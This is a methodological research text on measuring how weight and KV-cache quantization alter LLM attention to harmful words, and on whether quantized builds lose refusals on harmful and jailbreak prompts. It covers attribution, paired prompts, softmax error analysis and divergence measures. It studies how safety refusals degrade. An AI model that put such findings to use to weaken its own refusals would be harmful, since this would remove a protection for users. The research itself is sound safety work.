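The simplest way to mark harmful words is by hand. This works for plain requests but works poorly for jailbreak prompts, where the harm may come from combining several innocent phrases. The model processes tokens rather than words, and a rare word that an annotator marks can take up three or four tokens. Attention weights are shares, so adding the weights on those tokens gives the attention to the whole word.

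Deletion selects tokens by measurement instead of an annotator's judgement. This means removing each token in turn, rerunning the original model and recording how far the margin of refusal over compliance falls. If the margin is 3 with a certain word and −1 without it, that word contributes 4. Removing a token shifts every later token by one place, which can alter attention, so substituting a neutral token is usually better. The method can also miss redundant words. If a request names the same weapon twice, deleting only one mention may not change the margin.

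Deletion takes one run per token. Gradient attribution estimates the same quantity from one run forward and one backward:

sᵢ = eᵢ · ∂m/∂eᵢ

Here *m* is the refusal margin and eᵢ is the embedding of token *i*. The gradient ∂m/∂eᵢ gives the change in the margin for a small change in the embedding, so its product with eᵢ estimates how much the margin would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. This linear estimate can be badly wrong because shrinking the embedding to zero is a large change. Checking the top few tokens by deleting them takes little compute.

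Both methods detect both direct and indirect influence. For example, the last instruction token might attend to the harmful word, and the last template token might then attend to the last instruction token. The template token's direct attention to the harmful word could then be close to zero even if the model refuses because of that word. This is a reason to keep the last instruction token's row of the attention pattern as well as the template tokens' rows.

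Paired prompts show most directly how a difference in meaning affects attention. One such pair is "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?". If "process" and "person" are single tokens, as they are in most large vocabularies, the prompts have the same length and differ at only one position. Both end in a question mark, which avoids the problem of unmatched endings. Because the model computes each position from only that token and the ones before it, its computations at "kill" are identical in both prompts, in every layer. Any difference must start at "person", so that is the token to mark, even though "kill" is the more alarming word. XSTest, the set of 250 safe prompts on which Kaya measured refusals of harmless requests, is a good source for the harmless prompt in each pair, because many of its prompts contain alarming words with harmless meanings.

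A pair of prompts also helps to separate damage to safety from general damage to attention. Suppose a head in the original model gives "person" a weight of 0.30 and "process" a weight of 0.10. In one quantized build the weights are 0.24 and 0.04. Both have dropped by 0.06, so the contrast between the two words is still 0.20. In another build the weights are 0.24 and 0.10, so the contrast has shrunk to 0.14 and the head distinguishes the harmful word less well. Measuring only the harmful prompt would show the same drop in both builds.

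Park and colleagues applied the same principle when they asked "How can I make the item in the image?" about pictures of ordinary objects, such as chairs, and pictures of weapons. Because the question stayed the same, only the picture could account for a difference in what the model computed. No published study seems to have used such pairs to compare attention before and after quantization, so using them here is a proposal.

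Relying on pairs alone would be unwise because jailbreak prompts rarely have a harmless version that differs by one word, and those were the prompts on which Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B changed its behaviour. Deletion is the better method for these prompts.

### The same tokens in both models

Two models can receive different inputs without anyone noticing. Llama's chat template inserts the current date, so a copy tested a day later gets a different prompt unless the date is fixed, as it was in Kaya's study. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt. Kaya sent prompts to llama.cpp as token ids, the integers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary, and checked that the server had processed as many tokens as it received.

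The reply tokens have to match too, because once the two models write different words, their later positions no longer correspond. Forcing the same reply tokens on both models fixes this, whether or not they would have generated those tokens. For each prompt, it is useful to force the opening of the original model's refusal and a compliant opening in separate runs. The refusal shows what the models attend to while they continue to refuse, and the compliant opening shows whether they still attend to the harmful word after the reply has begun to comply.

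One pass over the prompt and the forced reply gives the attention rows for every position, because masking prevents later tokens from affecting earlier rows, so neither model needs to generate anything. The attention used to predict a token is in the row of the token before it, which makes it easy to read the wrong row. For example, the attention used to predict the first reply token is in the row of the last template token.

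### Getting the weights out

Most software for running models never stores an attention pattern. Fused attention kernels, which combine the steps of the attention formula into one operation on the graphics processor, compute the pattern in small blocks and write only the final output to main memory, so the weights can't be read afterward. *FlashAttention* (2022) proved that its version returns exactly softmax(QKᵀ)V while using extra memory that grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square.

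Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has a slower setting called "eager" that computes the full attention pattern. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library can return one array per layer, containing the weights after the softmax for every head and every pair of positions. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that a user can also register a custom attention function, which receives the queries, keys and values and may return the weights. That function needs a matching mask function. Without one, the library passes no mask, and the model may read later tokens without an error message.

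Such an error once occurred in the Transformers library, which applied the wrong masking in Llama and several other models when the user requested attention weights. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected it and added tests that the eager and fused outputs match. Anyone extracting weights can make the same comparison on a few prompts. It is also worth checking that every row adds up to 1 and gives no weight to later tokens.

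In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change in a large attention weight. Using 32 bits both to compute the softmax and to save the result avoids this, but doubles the storage needed.

### Which rows to keep

For a 512-token prompt, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 32 × 32 × 512² attention weights, which take up 512 MiB at 2 bytes each. The last row of each head's attention pattern has only 512 weights, so storing just those rows takes 1 MiB.

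| Rows kept at 16 bits | One prompt | 562 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 512 MiB | 281 GiB |
| 16 | 16 MiB | 8.8 GiB |
| Last row only | 1 MiB | 562 MiB |

These figures are for one model, and the memory needed to store all the attention weights grows with the square of the sequence length. At 4,096 tokens, a single prompt would need 32 GiB. Sixteen rows of each attention matrix are enough to cover the last instruction token, a few template tokens and the first eight tokens of a reply.

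A hook, which is a small function that the software calls each time a layer finishes, makes this practical. It copies the chosen rows to ordinary memory and releases the rest, so the machine never holds more than about one layer's pattern at once, or 16 MiB in this example. This works only if the eager setting returns the weights to the layer and the hook leaves no second reference to the full array.

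### Builds that hide their attention

Many quantized builds run in programs such as llama.cpp and mlx-lm, which have no comparable setting for returning attention weights. One can instead convert the build to a dense model, with a 16-bit number for every weight, as Kaya did for the W + E builds. To do this, one computes the weights from the stored integers and scales and writes them into a copy of the original model. The copy takes up as much memory as the original but keeps the build's rounding errors. Both models then run in the same software with the same attention code, so a difference between them can't come from the kernels.

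The rebuild needs to be checked against the real build before anyone relies on its attention weights. Kaya required the two builds' average log-probability per token to agree within 0.005 and their most probable first token to match on at least 98% of 200 prompts.

AWQ folds its input scaling into a neighbouring layer, so copying only the quantized matrices from an AWQ build would leave that scaling out. A dense rebuild also omits anything the runtime does during computation, such as quantizing the KV cache. Comparing the rebuild with the original build can therefore help show whether a fault comes from the weights or the runtime. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and invented a new user message in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts. The dense rebuild did so in 8.5%, which indicates that the fault lay mainly in the weights rather than the runtime.

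### Attention sinks and shared keys

Many heads give most of their attention to an attention sink, usually the first token of the prompt, so the largest weight in a row is often unrelated to meaning. The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights in each row add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

Attention sinks can make a comparison misleading. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.80 and the harmful word 0.06 in the original model, and 0.85 and 0.045 in the quantized copy. The harmful word has lost a quarter of its weight, but so have the tokens outside the sink as a whole. Its share of their weight is therefore still 0.30 (0.06/0.20 in the original and 0.045/0.15 in the copy). Both the weight and the share belong in the results, because the smaller weight reduces what the head copies from the harmful word even when the share is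 unchanged.

Some models, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, have a sink built into the attention formula. This sink takes a share of attention without being a token, so the weights on the real tokens add up to less than 1, and the check on row sums has to include the sink's share. Hugging Face's guide to these models, *gpt oss*, warns that the sinks require access to the scores before the softmax, which rules out the library's standard fused kernel.

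Grouped-query attention reduces the number of independent measurements in a comparison. In the original transformer, every head had its own keys and values, but many newer models save memory by letting several heads share them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. If rounding alters the key for "person", it alters the scores that all four heads compute for that word. The changes differ in size because each head multiplies the key by its own query, but they have a common cause. If all four heads lose attention to "person", that is therefore weaker evidence than the same loss in four heads with separate keys, and a cautious analyst would count the group as one measurement.

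### Combining the heads

Even one reading position and one marked word leave 1,024 weights in a model of this size. Park and colleagues reduced a similar set to one number. For each head *h* in layer *l*, they took the largest weight that any text token *t* gave to a picture token *j*:

aⱼ(l,h) = maxₜ aⱼ,ₜ(l,h)

They then ranked the heads by attention strength and averaged this maximum over the top three. Earlier work had found that only a few heads connect words to regions of a picture, so averaging over all the heads would have obscured their signal. They used the top-three average as a proxy for safety-relevant attention while the model produced its first reply token.

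The measure can be applied to text if *j* is the harmful word and *t* ranges over the template tokens. But when comparing two builds, choosing the top heads separately in each model can hide the damage. Suppose the four strongest heads in the original have maxima of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.29, so the top three average 0.35. In the quantized copy, the strongest head falls to 0.10 and the others stay the same. The copy's new top three average 0.31, only slightly lower, while the original's top three average 0.25 when measured in the copy.

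The maximum over reading positions has the same weakness, since it can come from one template token in the original model and another in the quantized copy. Choosing the heads and reading positions in the original model and using the same ones in the copy avoids this problem. The chosen heads still may not matter for refusal, because a head can attend strongly to a harmful word without affecting whether the model refuses.

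## How rounding error changes attention

Errors from weight and cache quantization affect an attention weight only through a dot product and a softmax. Some cancel in these steps, and others never appear in the attention pattern.

### From a rounded number to a score

When a head reads from one position, it gives each token *j* a score sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d. Suppose quantization changes the query by Δq and the key by Δkⱼ. Multiplying out the new product and subtracting the old one gives the score error:

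δⱼ = (Δq·kⱼ + q·Δkⱼ + Δq·Δkⱼ)/√d

The last term is a product of two errors, so it is negligible when both are small.

In a weight-quantized build, the key is the key matrix W times xⱼ, the vector that the layer receives for token *j*. Both can be wrong. If rounding adds an error E to the matrix, and earlier layers have changed the vector by Δxⱼ, then

Δkⱼ ≈ E xⱼ + W Δxⱼ

The same holds for the query. E xⱼ comes from rounding in this layer, while W Δxⱼ is inherited from the layers before it.

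Error inherited from earlier layers can do great damage. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to quantize only the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits. They tested it on factual questions that both the original model and the 4-bit build had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 41.7% with two layers quantized and to 2.5% with six, although the other 26 layers kept their original matrices. A changed attention weight in a late layer may therefore come from error in a much earlier layer.

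### From a score to an attention weight

The softmax gives aⱼ = e^{sⱼ}/Σₜ e^{sₜ}. Adding δⱼ to a score multiplies its exponential by e^{δⱼ}. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the old total then gives the new attention weight:

a′ⱼ = aⱼ e^{δⱼ} / Σₜ aₜ e^{δₜ}

For small errors, e^δ is close to 1 + δ. The denominator is then about 1 + δ̄, where δ̄ = Σₜ aₜδₜ is the average error weighted by attention, and the change is

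a′ⱼ − aⱼ ≈ aⱼ(δⱼ − δ̄)

In the earlier example, "How do I kill a Python process?", tokens A and B are the two tokens that had a score of 0.

| Score error | "kill" | "process" | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 on every token | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 on "kill" only | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| +2 on token A only | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

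If every token's score has the same error, the attention weights don't change, because the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator. If the errors differ, the ratio of token i's weight to token j's changes by a factor of e^{δᵢ − δⱼ}. When token A's score rises by 2 points, "kill" loses a third of its attention even though its own score is exact. If a harmful word loses attention in a quantized copy, it is worth checking which token gained that attention.

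The linear formula works well for the error of −0.5 but not for the error of +2, where it predicts a weight of 0.23 for token A instead of 0.40. Errors of that size do occur. *DeCo-Attention* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two formulas for video-generating models whose queries and keys are rounded to 4 bits, and reports that δⱼ − δ̄ can exceed 1, at which point most of a head's attention can move to a different token.

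There is also a limit on how far a whole row can change. *Read What Matters* (2026) proves that the root-sum-square of the changes in attention weight is at most half the root-sum-square of the score errors. An error shared by every token doesn't change the weights, so subtracting the average error from each token's error first gives a tighter limit. For the error of −0.5 on "kill", this tighter limit is 0.22 and the actual change is 0.15.

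Errors that average zero can still shift attention, because a positive error raises a score's exponential more than an equal negative error lowers it. For normally distributed errors δ with variance σ², *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) gives the average of e^δ as e^{σ²/2}. This factor cancels if every token's score is equally noisy. If one token's score had an error with a standard deviation of 1 and the others had almost none, that token's exponential would be on average 1.65 times as large as it would be without the error.

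Because the linear formula includes the factor aⱼ, the same error has different effects in different heads. An error on token *j* alone changes its weight by about aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)δⱼ, which is largest when aⱼ is 0.5 and close to zero when aⱼ is near 0 or 1. *KVTuner* (Li, Xing et al., 2025) concludes that heads with concentrated attention are the ones that withstand low-precision keys. Its proof covers the extreme case in which one token receives nearly all the attention.

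That conclusion may not carry over to refusal. Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.90 and a harmful word has a weight of 0.05. An error of −0.5 in the harmful word's score before softmax lowers its weight to 0.031. The weights hardly change in absolute terms, but the head now copies almost 40% less from the word that should trigger refusal.

### Errors in queries, keys and values

A head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. If quantization changes both the weights and the values, the output changes by

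o′ − o = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼΔvⱼ + Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)Δvⱼ

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) splits the error in the same way, into a key term, a value term and a small cross-term. The value term does not change the attention pattern in its own layer, but it can change the patterns in later layers through the residual stream.

The amount an attention comparison can reveal depends on which of these errors does the most harm. When software rounds the queries and keys themselves, their errors usually do the most. He et al. tested this on the three most sensitive layers of Wan2.2, a video model. Rounding only the queries and keys to 4 bits changed the attention output by 30%, while rounding only the attention weights and values changed it by 7%.

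Nearly all of that damage came from errors in the keys. With other improvements in place, the error was 18.7%. Correcting the main part of the key error reduced it to 4.0%, whereas correcting only the query error left it at 18.4%. This may be because a query error adds Δq·kⱼ to the score of token j, and if all the keys have a large component in common, most of this contribution is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. Key errors differ from token to token, so they don't cancel in this way.

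Language models differ in how much lowering the precision of cached keys affects them. Li and colleagues measured perplexity with different precisions for cached keys and values. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity was 9.56 with both at 8 bits, 9.39 with the values cut to 4 bits, and 220.83 with the keys cut to 4 bits instead. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the three figures were 9.95, 9.94 and 9.99, and a large difference appeared only at 2 bits.

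Rounding the value matrices can cause more errors than rounding the query and key matrices. Zhou and colleagues collected 2,116 factual questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly and its 4-bit GPTQ version got wrong. They then quantized one part of the model at a time. The model still answered 89.7% of these questions correctly with only the query and key matrices at 4 bits, but 54.4% with only the value matrices at 4 bits. The gap was also large in Mistral-7B (89.9% against 65.7%), but small in Qwen3-8B (71.0% against 69.0%).

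These tests measured factual recall, and refusal may depend on different parts of the model. But if value errors also cause lost refusals in weight-quantized builds, comparing attention weights would miss the damage in the layer where it starts.

### Outlier channels

The few channels with unusually wide ranges are mainly a problem for keys. *KVQuant* (2024) calls them outlier channels and finds milder outliers in the values. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) reports that most tokens have similar numbers within an outlier channel.

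A small example shows why this is harmful. Take two tokens whose keys have four channels each:

- Token 1 has the key (−8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4).
- Token 2 has the key (−8, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4).

With the query (1, 2, −2, 2), the scores are −2.8 and −5.2, so token 1 gets 92% of the attention the two tokens share. If each key is rounded to 4 bits with one scale per token, the −8 sets the step size to 1. Every 0.4 then rounds to zero, the two keys become identical, and each token gets half of the shared attention. The outlier made the step size too large to preserve the differences between the keys, even though it added the same amount to both scores and so didn't help distinguish the tokens.

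Giving each channel its own scale largely avoids this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found that it cut the relative error of 4-bit keys from 19.6% to 8.1%, while the error of the values hardly changed (12.7% against 12.5%). However, *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) explains that the 4-bit units on recent graphics processors can't use per-channel scales, because they need one scale for each run of 16 or 32 channels within a token. Its method first subtracts a fixed offset from every key, which shifts all the scores for a query equally and so doesn't change the softmax output.

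The problem mainly affects the KV cache. Weight quantizers usually group weights within a single row of a matrix, and each row produces one channel of the key, so a large channel doesn't make the quantization steps of the others coarser.

### Distorted query and key matrices

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah and colleagues used llama.cpp to make eight builds, from 8 bits down to 2, of each of four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They compared the distribution of stored numbers in each projection matrix with the original. Down to the 4-bit K format, the mean, spread and shape stayed about the same. The query and key matrices changed sharply at 3 and 2 bits, while the value and output matrices stayed stable until 2 bits.

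The file format may explain much of this difference. In the standard 3-bit build, Debian's packaged copy of the quantization code, *llama-quant.cpp*, gives the query and key matrices 3 bits and the value and output matrices at least 4. Kawrakow (2023), in *Quantization improvements for k_quants*, notes that queries and keys are the only attention matrices stored at 2 bits in the "2-bit" format. An older format such as Q4_0 is a fairer test because it treats the four matrices alike, and in the study it barely changed the statistics of any of them.

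One of the study's measures is also hard to interpret. The KL divergence between the distributions of weights before and after quantization exceeded 5 for queries and keys at 3 bits but was only about 0.75 at 2 bits, where the models performed much worse. This divergence doesn't depend on which weight has which value, so shuffling the weights in a matrix would ruin the model but leave the divergence at zero.

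The behavioural results have a different problem, a jump in perplexity at 8 bits in all four models. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 8.16 in the original to 10.23 at 8 bits, then only to 10.50 in the 4-bit K format. Rounding is an unlikely cause, since Kawrakow measured perplexities of 5.7963 at 16 bits and 5.7986 at 8 bits for Llama-2-7B. The originals and the quantized builds probably went through different software or were tested with different settings. Comparing the lower-bit builds with the 8-bit build would avoid most of this problem.

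The same gap affects correctness agreement, the study's measure of whether two models succeed on the same questions. It is the share of all questions that both models answer correctly. The highest value was 0.682, for Mistral-7B's 6-bit build on a science test, and Rababah and colleagues describe this as a "decision flip rate" of 31.8%. But subtracting from 1 also counts the questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the build 71.0%, which allows a full breakdown:

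| Mistral-7B, original and 6-bit build | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 68.2% |
| Only the original right | 12.6% |
| Only the build right | 2.8% |
| Both wrong | 16.4% |

Correctness changed on 15.4% of questions, about half the stated rate. The study's formula would give a flip rate of 19.2% if the original model were compared with itself. An audit of refusals should instead divide the number of flips by the number of prompts the original model refused.

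### Direct measurements of attention

A few studies have measured attention under quantization, though not on harmful prompts. Li and colleagues rounded the cached keys of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20 mathematics prompts, one layer at a time so that errors couldn't accumulate. The average change in attention weight grew 13.9-fold from 8 to 4 bits and 4.6-fold from 4 to 2. The rounding step grows 17-fold and 5-fold, so the average change was nearly proportional to the step.

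Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *TopoQuant*, ran the four models from their earlier study on multiple-choice questions. In each layer they averaged the last token's attention over all heads, left out special tokens and checked whether the original and the build attended most to the same token. These are the rates of agreement on the science test:

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit K format | 2-bit K format |
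|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The results for Vicuna and Mistral look like the effect of rounding, but the Llama results don't. For Llama, the top token changes in a quarter of cases at 8 bits, and the much larger error at 4 bits adds only one to three points, which is implausible if rounding is the cause. A mismatch between the two runs, perhaps in the input tokens, seems more likely. An 8-bit control like Kaya's would therefore be useful here too. If its attention already differs a lot from the original's, the setup needs checking first.

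The same study tested whether changes in the matrices can predict agreement in attention without running any prompts. On a common-sense test, measures of how the vectors in each matrix cluster explained at most 41% of the variation in agreement. Basic facts about the build, such as its bit width and the position of the layer, explained up to 72%, and the two combined explained 85%. The matrices therefore add some information but are a poor substitute for measuring attention.

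Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against relying on attention at 4 bits. They measured attention on the questions that the original Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly and the 4-bit build got wrong. The 4-bit build's attention was only slightly more spread out than the original's and mostly followed the same pattern. At 2 bits, by contrast, attention was spread thinly in every layer and had moved far from the original pattern. However, their measure of spread averages over all heads, so it could hide a large change in a few of them.

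## Measuring the difference between two attention patterns

After extracting the attention weights from both models, an analyst must reduce the two rows of numbers to one measure of change. Most standard measures count each token in proportion to the attention it receives. A harmful word often receives little, so it can lose most of its attention with little change in the measure.

For example, in the original model, one head's attention row at the last template token might give 0.70 to the first token of the prompt (an attention sink), 0.20 to another word in the request and 0.10 to the harmful word. If quantization lowers the harmful word's score by 1 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the harmful word's exponential shrinks to 0.37 of its original value, and the total shrinks to 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.037 = 0.937 of its original value. Dividing by that total gives new weights of 0.747,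 0.213 and 0.039, so the harmful word loses 61% of its attention.

### Measures of the marked tokens

Let A be the total attention on the marked tokens in the original model and A′ the total in the quantized copy. The simplest measure is the difference A′ − A, which is −0.061 in this example. A head copies from each token in proportion to its attention weight, so the difference shows how much less of the harmful word reaches the residual stream. This measure is less useful for a head that originally gave the word a small weight. A fall from 0.010 to 0.001 is a difference of only −0.009, even though the head's attention to the word has dropped by 90%.

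The log ratio, log(A′/A), measures the relative loss and is −0.93 here. For a single marked token *h*, the softmax formula gives

log(a′ₕ/aₕ) = δₕ − log Σₜ aₜe^{δₜ}

where δₜ is the score error on token *t*. In the example this is −1 + 0.065, so the log ratio nearly recovers the score error. That makes it useful for tracing a loss of attention back to rounding. Its weakness is tiny weights. A change from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a log ratio of +1.1, though neither weight has much effect on the head's output. A simple remedy is to use only heads in which the original model gives the marked tokens some minimum weight, such as 0.01.

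Neither measure shows which tokens gained the lost attention, and both depend on marking the right tokens. If the model detects the harm at an unmarked token, both measures can stay at zero while attention to that token collapses.

### Measures of the whole row

The other common measures need no marked tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(a‖a′) = Σₜ aₜ log(aₜ/a′ₜ). It is zero when the rows are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. (The KL divergences that Rababah and colleagues reported for query and key matrices compare stored numbers, so they are not comparable with these.)

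The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the KL divergence of each row from the average of the two rows, m = (a + a′)/2, and averages the results, ½KL(a‖m) + ½KL(a′‖m). It is the same whichever model comes first and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

Total variation is ½Σₜ|a′ₜ − aₜ|, the share of attention that has moved from some tokens to others. Entropy, −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ, measures how widely a row spreads its attention, so the difference in entropy between the two rows measures how much that spread has changed. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two rows divided by the product of their Euclidean norms, and it is 1 when the rows are identical.

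The table gives all seven measures for the example and for a different error that leaves the harmful word's score unchanged and lowers the other word's score by 0.71.

| Measure | Harmful word's score falls by 1 | Other word's score falls by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention on the harmful word | −0.061 | +0.011 |
| Log ratio of that attention | −0.93 | +0.11 |
| KL divergence | 0.035 | 0.035 |
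| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Total variation | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Change in entropy | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.991 |

The second error increases the attention on the harmful word. Yet its KL divergence is the same as the first error's, its entropy change is almost the same, and the other three whole-row measures are larger for it. None of the five measures can therefore rank builds by how much attention their harmful words have lost.

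Cosine similarity stays close to 1 because it depends on products of weights, and the sink's product is much larger than the others. Entropy is worse because it wouldn't change at all if the harmful word and the other word swapped weights.

Measures based on ranking also miss the loss. In *TopoQuant*, Rababah and colleagues checked whether the most attended token was the same in both models and how much the top three tokens overlapped. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both sets, so one mismatch in three gives 2/4, or 0.5. They preferred the top three because a trivial reordering can change the top token. In the example, the three tokens keep their order, so both measures would show perfect agreement.

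### Why the KL divergence is so small

The quantized weight is a′ₜ = aₜe^{δₜ}/Z, where Z = Σₜ aₜe^{δₜ}. Therefore log(aₜ/a′ₜ) = log Z − δₜ, and averaging this over the row with weights aₜ gives

KL(a‖a′) = log Σₜ aₜe^{δₜ} − Σₜ aₜδₜ

In the example, the first term is log 0.937 = −0.065 and the second adds 0.10 × 1 = 0.100, which makes 0.035. For small errors, expanding the exponential and the logarithm cancels the first-order terms and leaves

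KL(a‖a′) ≈ ½ Σₜ aₜ(δₜ − δ̄)²

This is half the variance of the score error, with each token weighted by its attention. The variance in the example is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the approximation gives 0.045. This estimate is somewhat too high because an error of 1 isn't small.

The divergence is low because of the factor aₜ. The only error in the row is on the harmful word, which has just a tenth of the weight. The same error of −1 on the first token would give a divergence of 0.116, more than three times as much.

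A low KL divergence limits the damage, but often too loosely to be useful. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's weight can change by more than √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.035, the limit is 0.13, which is more than the harmful word's entire weight.

KL divergence is a better guide to the head's output as a whole. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* compared three ways of quantizing simulated keys and values. They produced different amounts of divergence at 4 bits, but for all three, divergence had the same relation to the share of the five most attended tokens that dropped out of the top five and to the error in the output's direction. The simulated tokens had no meaning, so the study doesn't show whether this relation holds for the content that refusal depends on.

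The same weighting matters when a quantizer uses KL divergence as a target. *ABQ-LLM* (2024) compared attention patterns before and after quantization and noted how heavily the original model attends to the first token. It added the KL divergence between the two patterns to its calibration loss. This should help preserve the pattern in general, but in a row like the one above, correcting the sink's score reduces the loss more than correcting an equal error in the harmful word's score.

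### Averaging over heads and leaving out the sink

Averaging over heads hides the loss further. If the head in the example is one of 32 in its layer and the other 31 don't change, the layer's average KL divergence is 0.035/32, or about 0.001 nats.

Averaging the attention patterns before comparing them, as *TopoQuant* did, hides even more. Suppose each of the other 31 heads gives 0.80 to the first token, 0.18 to the other word and 0.02 to the harmful word. The harmful word's average weight then falls from 0.0225 to 0.0206, so a 61% loss in one head appears as an 8% loss. The KL divergence between the averaged rows is about 400 times smaller than in the affected head. If another head gained 0.061 on the harmful word, the average weight wouldn't change.

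Leaving out the sink has the opposite effect. Without the first token, the remaining weights of 0.20 and 0.10 become shares of 0.667 and 0.333, and the quantized copy's shares are 0.845 and 0.155. The KL divergence rises from 0.035 to 0.097, while the harmful word's measured loss falls from 61% to 53%.

Whole-row measures are therefore more sensitive without the sink, but they can no longer show attention moving into it. If the sink's score rises and all the others stay exact, every other token loses the same fraction of its weight, and the divergence without the sink is zero. An exact formula keeps both parts:

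KL(row) = KL(sink against everything else) + (1 − a_sink) · KL(row without the sink)

In the example, the split between the sink and everything else contributes 0.006, and the changes among the other tokens contribute 0.3 × 0.097 = 0.029. The same calculation works for a split between marked and unmarked tokens, and it distinguishes the two errors in the table. That split contributes the whole 0.035 for the error on the harmful word, but less than 0.001 for the error on the other word.

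The sink's weight may also carry information about harm. *Surgery* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training, defines each head's "sink divergence" as the difference between its sink values on harmful data and on refusals, and uses it to separate the heads into two groups. Excluding the first token would remove this difference, so it is safer to report results both with and without that token.

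### What researchers have measured so far

No published study seems to have used these measures to compare an original model with its quantized copy on harmful prompts, though a study could have described the same comparison under another name. The closest known studies each lack part of this comparison.

Zhou and colleagues used the most similar method, measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the 16-bit model's attention and the quantized model's at the last token of the subject of a factual question. They also measured entropy, divided by its maximum for the number of tokens available so that early and late positions are comparable. At 4 bits, attention stayed closer to the original's on questions the quantized model still answered correctly than on those it now got wrong. This modestly supports the idea that changes in attention accompany failures at 4 bits. It doesn't show that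 they cause the failures, because difficult questions may be more sensitive to errors of every kind.

Xu and colleagues tested models with quantized caches on harmful prompts. They measured lost refusals and the size of the rounding error rather than the divergence between attention patterns, and used attention only to choose which layers to protect. *Surgery* compares harmful data with refusals in each attention head, but studies fine-tuning rather than quantization. Kaya tested quantized models on harmful prompts with suitable controls, but measured the refusal direction instead of attention.

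The comparison design below is therefore a proposal. It combines Kaya's controls with the measures described above.

### Subtracting the change on harmless prompts

A quantized head may attend less to all content words, harmful or not. Subtracting the change on a matched harmless prompt removes this general effect:

D = (A′ − A on the harmful prompt) − (A′ − A on the harmless prompt)

A negative D means that the harmful word lost more attention than its harmless counterpart. In the earlier example, a head gave "person" a weight of 0.30 and "process" 0.10. One build lowered these weights to 0.24 and 0.04, so D is zero. Another lowered "person" to 0.24 but left "process" at 0.10, so D is −0.06.

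Log ratios give a different result for the first of these builds. The weight on "person" fell by a fifth and the weight on "process" by three fifths, so the harmful-minus-harmless difference is +0.69, which would suggest that the head had become better at distinguishing the two words. Both calculations are correct, because the gap between the weights stayed at 0.20 while their ratio doubled from 3 to 6.

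The difference in weights seems the better main measure for judging whether the model will still refuse, because what a head passes to later layers depends on the weights themselves, not on their ratio. The log ratio is better for estimating score errors. An analyst who tries both and reports the more striking one will find too many effects, so the analyst has to choose before seeing the results.

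Jailbreak prompts rarely have such a counterpart, but the analyst can substitute a separate set of harmless requests in the same style, such as the 210 from the WildJailbreak collection on which Kaya measured unnecessary refusals. The analyst can use deletion to mark the most influential tokens in both sets, then subtract the average change on the harmless set from the average change on the harmful one. This evidence is weaker because the two sets differ in more than harm.

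### Two baselines

An 8-bit build should barely change attention, so it serves as a baseline for how much apparent change comes from the setup. In *TopoQuant*, allowing for this baseline reverses a comparison between two models. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the most attended token was the same in the 4-bit K format as in the original 67% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 90% of the time for Mistral-7B. At 8 bits, the rates were 68% and 99%, so going from 8 bits to 4 lowered the match rate by one point for Llama and nine points for Mistral.

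The 8-bit build's rounding steps are about 17 times smaller than the 4-bit build's, so it can't show what an ordinary error of 4-bit size would do. Measuring that effect requires random perturbations matched in size to the 4-bit error, like Kaya's shuffled and Gaussian builds. Any fixed error in the weights will shift the scores in some heads consistently from prompt to prompt, so a consistent change in the 4-bit build is informative only if it is larger than the changes in the random builds.

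Kaya made six random builds for each of the two models whose behaviour shifted, which is too few to settle this by ranking alone. The real build would have the largest loss of the seven by chance one time in seven. With 19 random builds, this would happen one time in 20, the usual 5% standard. Testing that many builds is more practical for attention than for behaviour, because each build needs only one pass over each prompt, with no text to generate or replies to judge.

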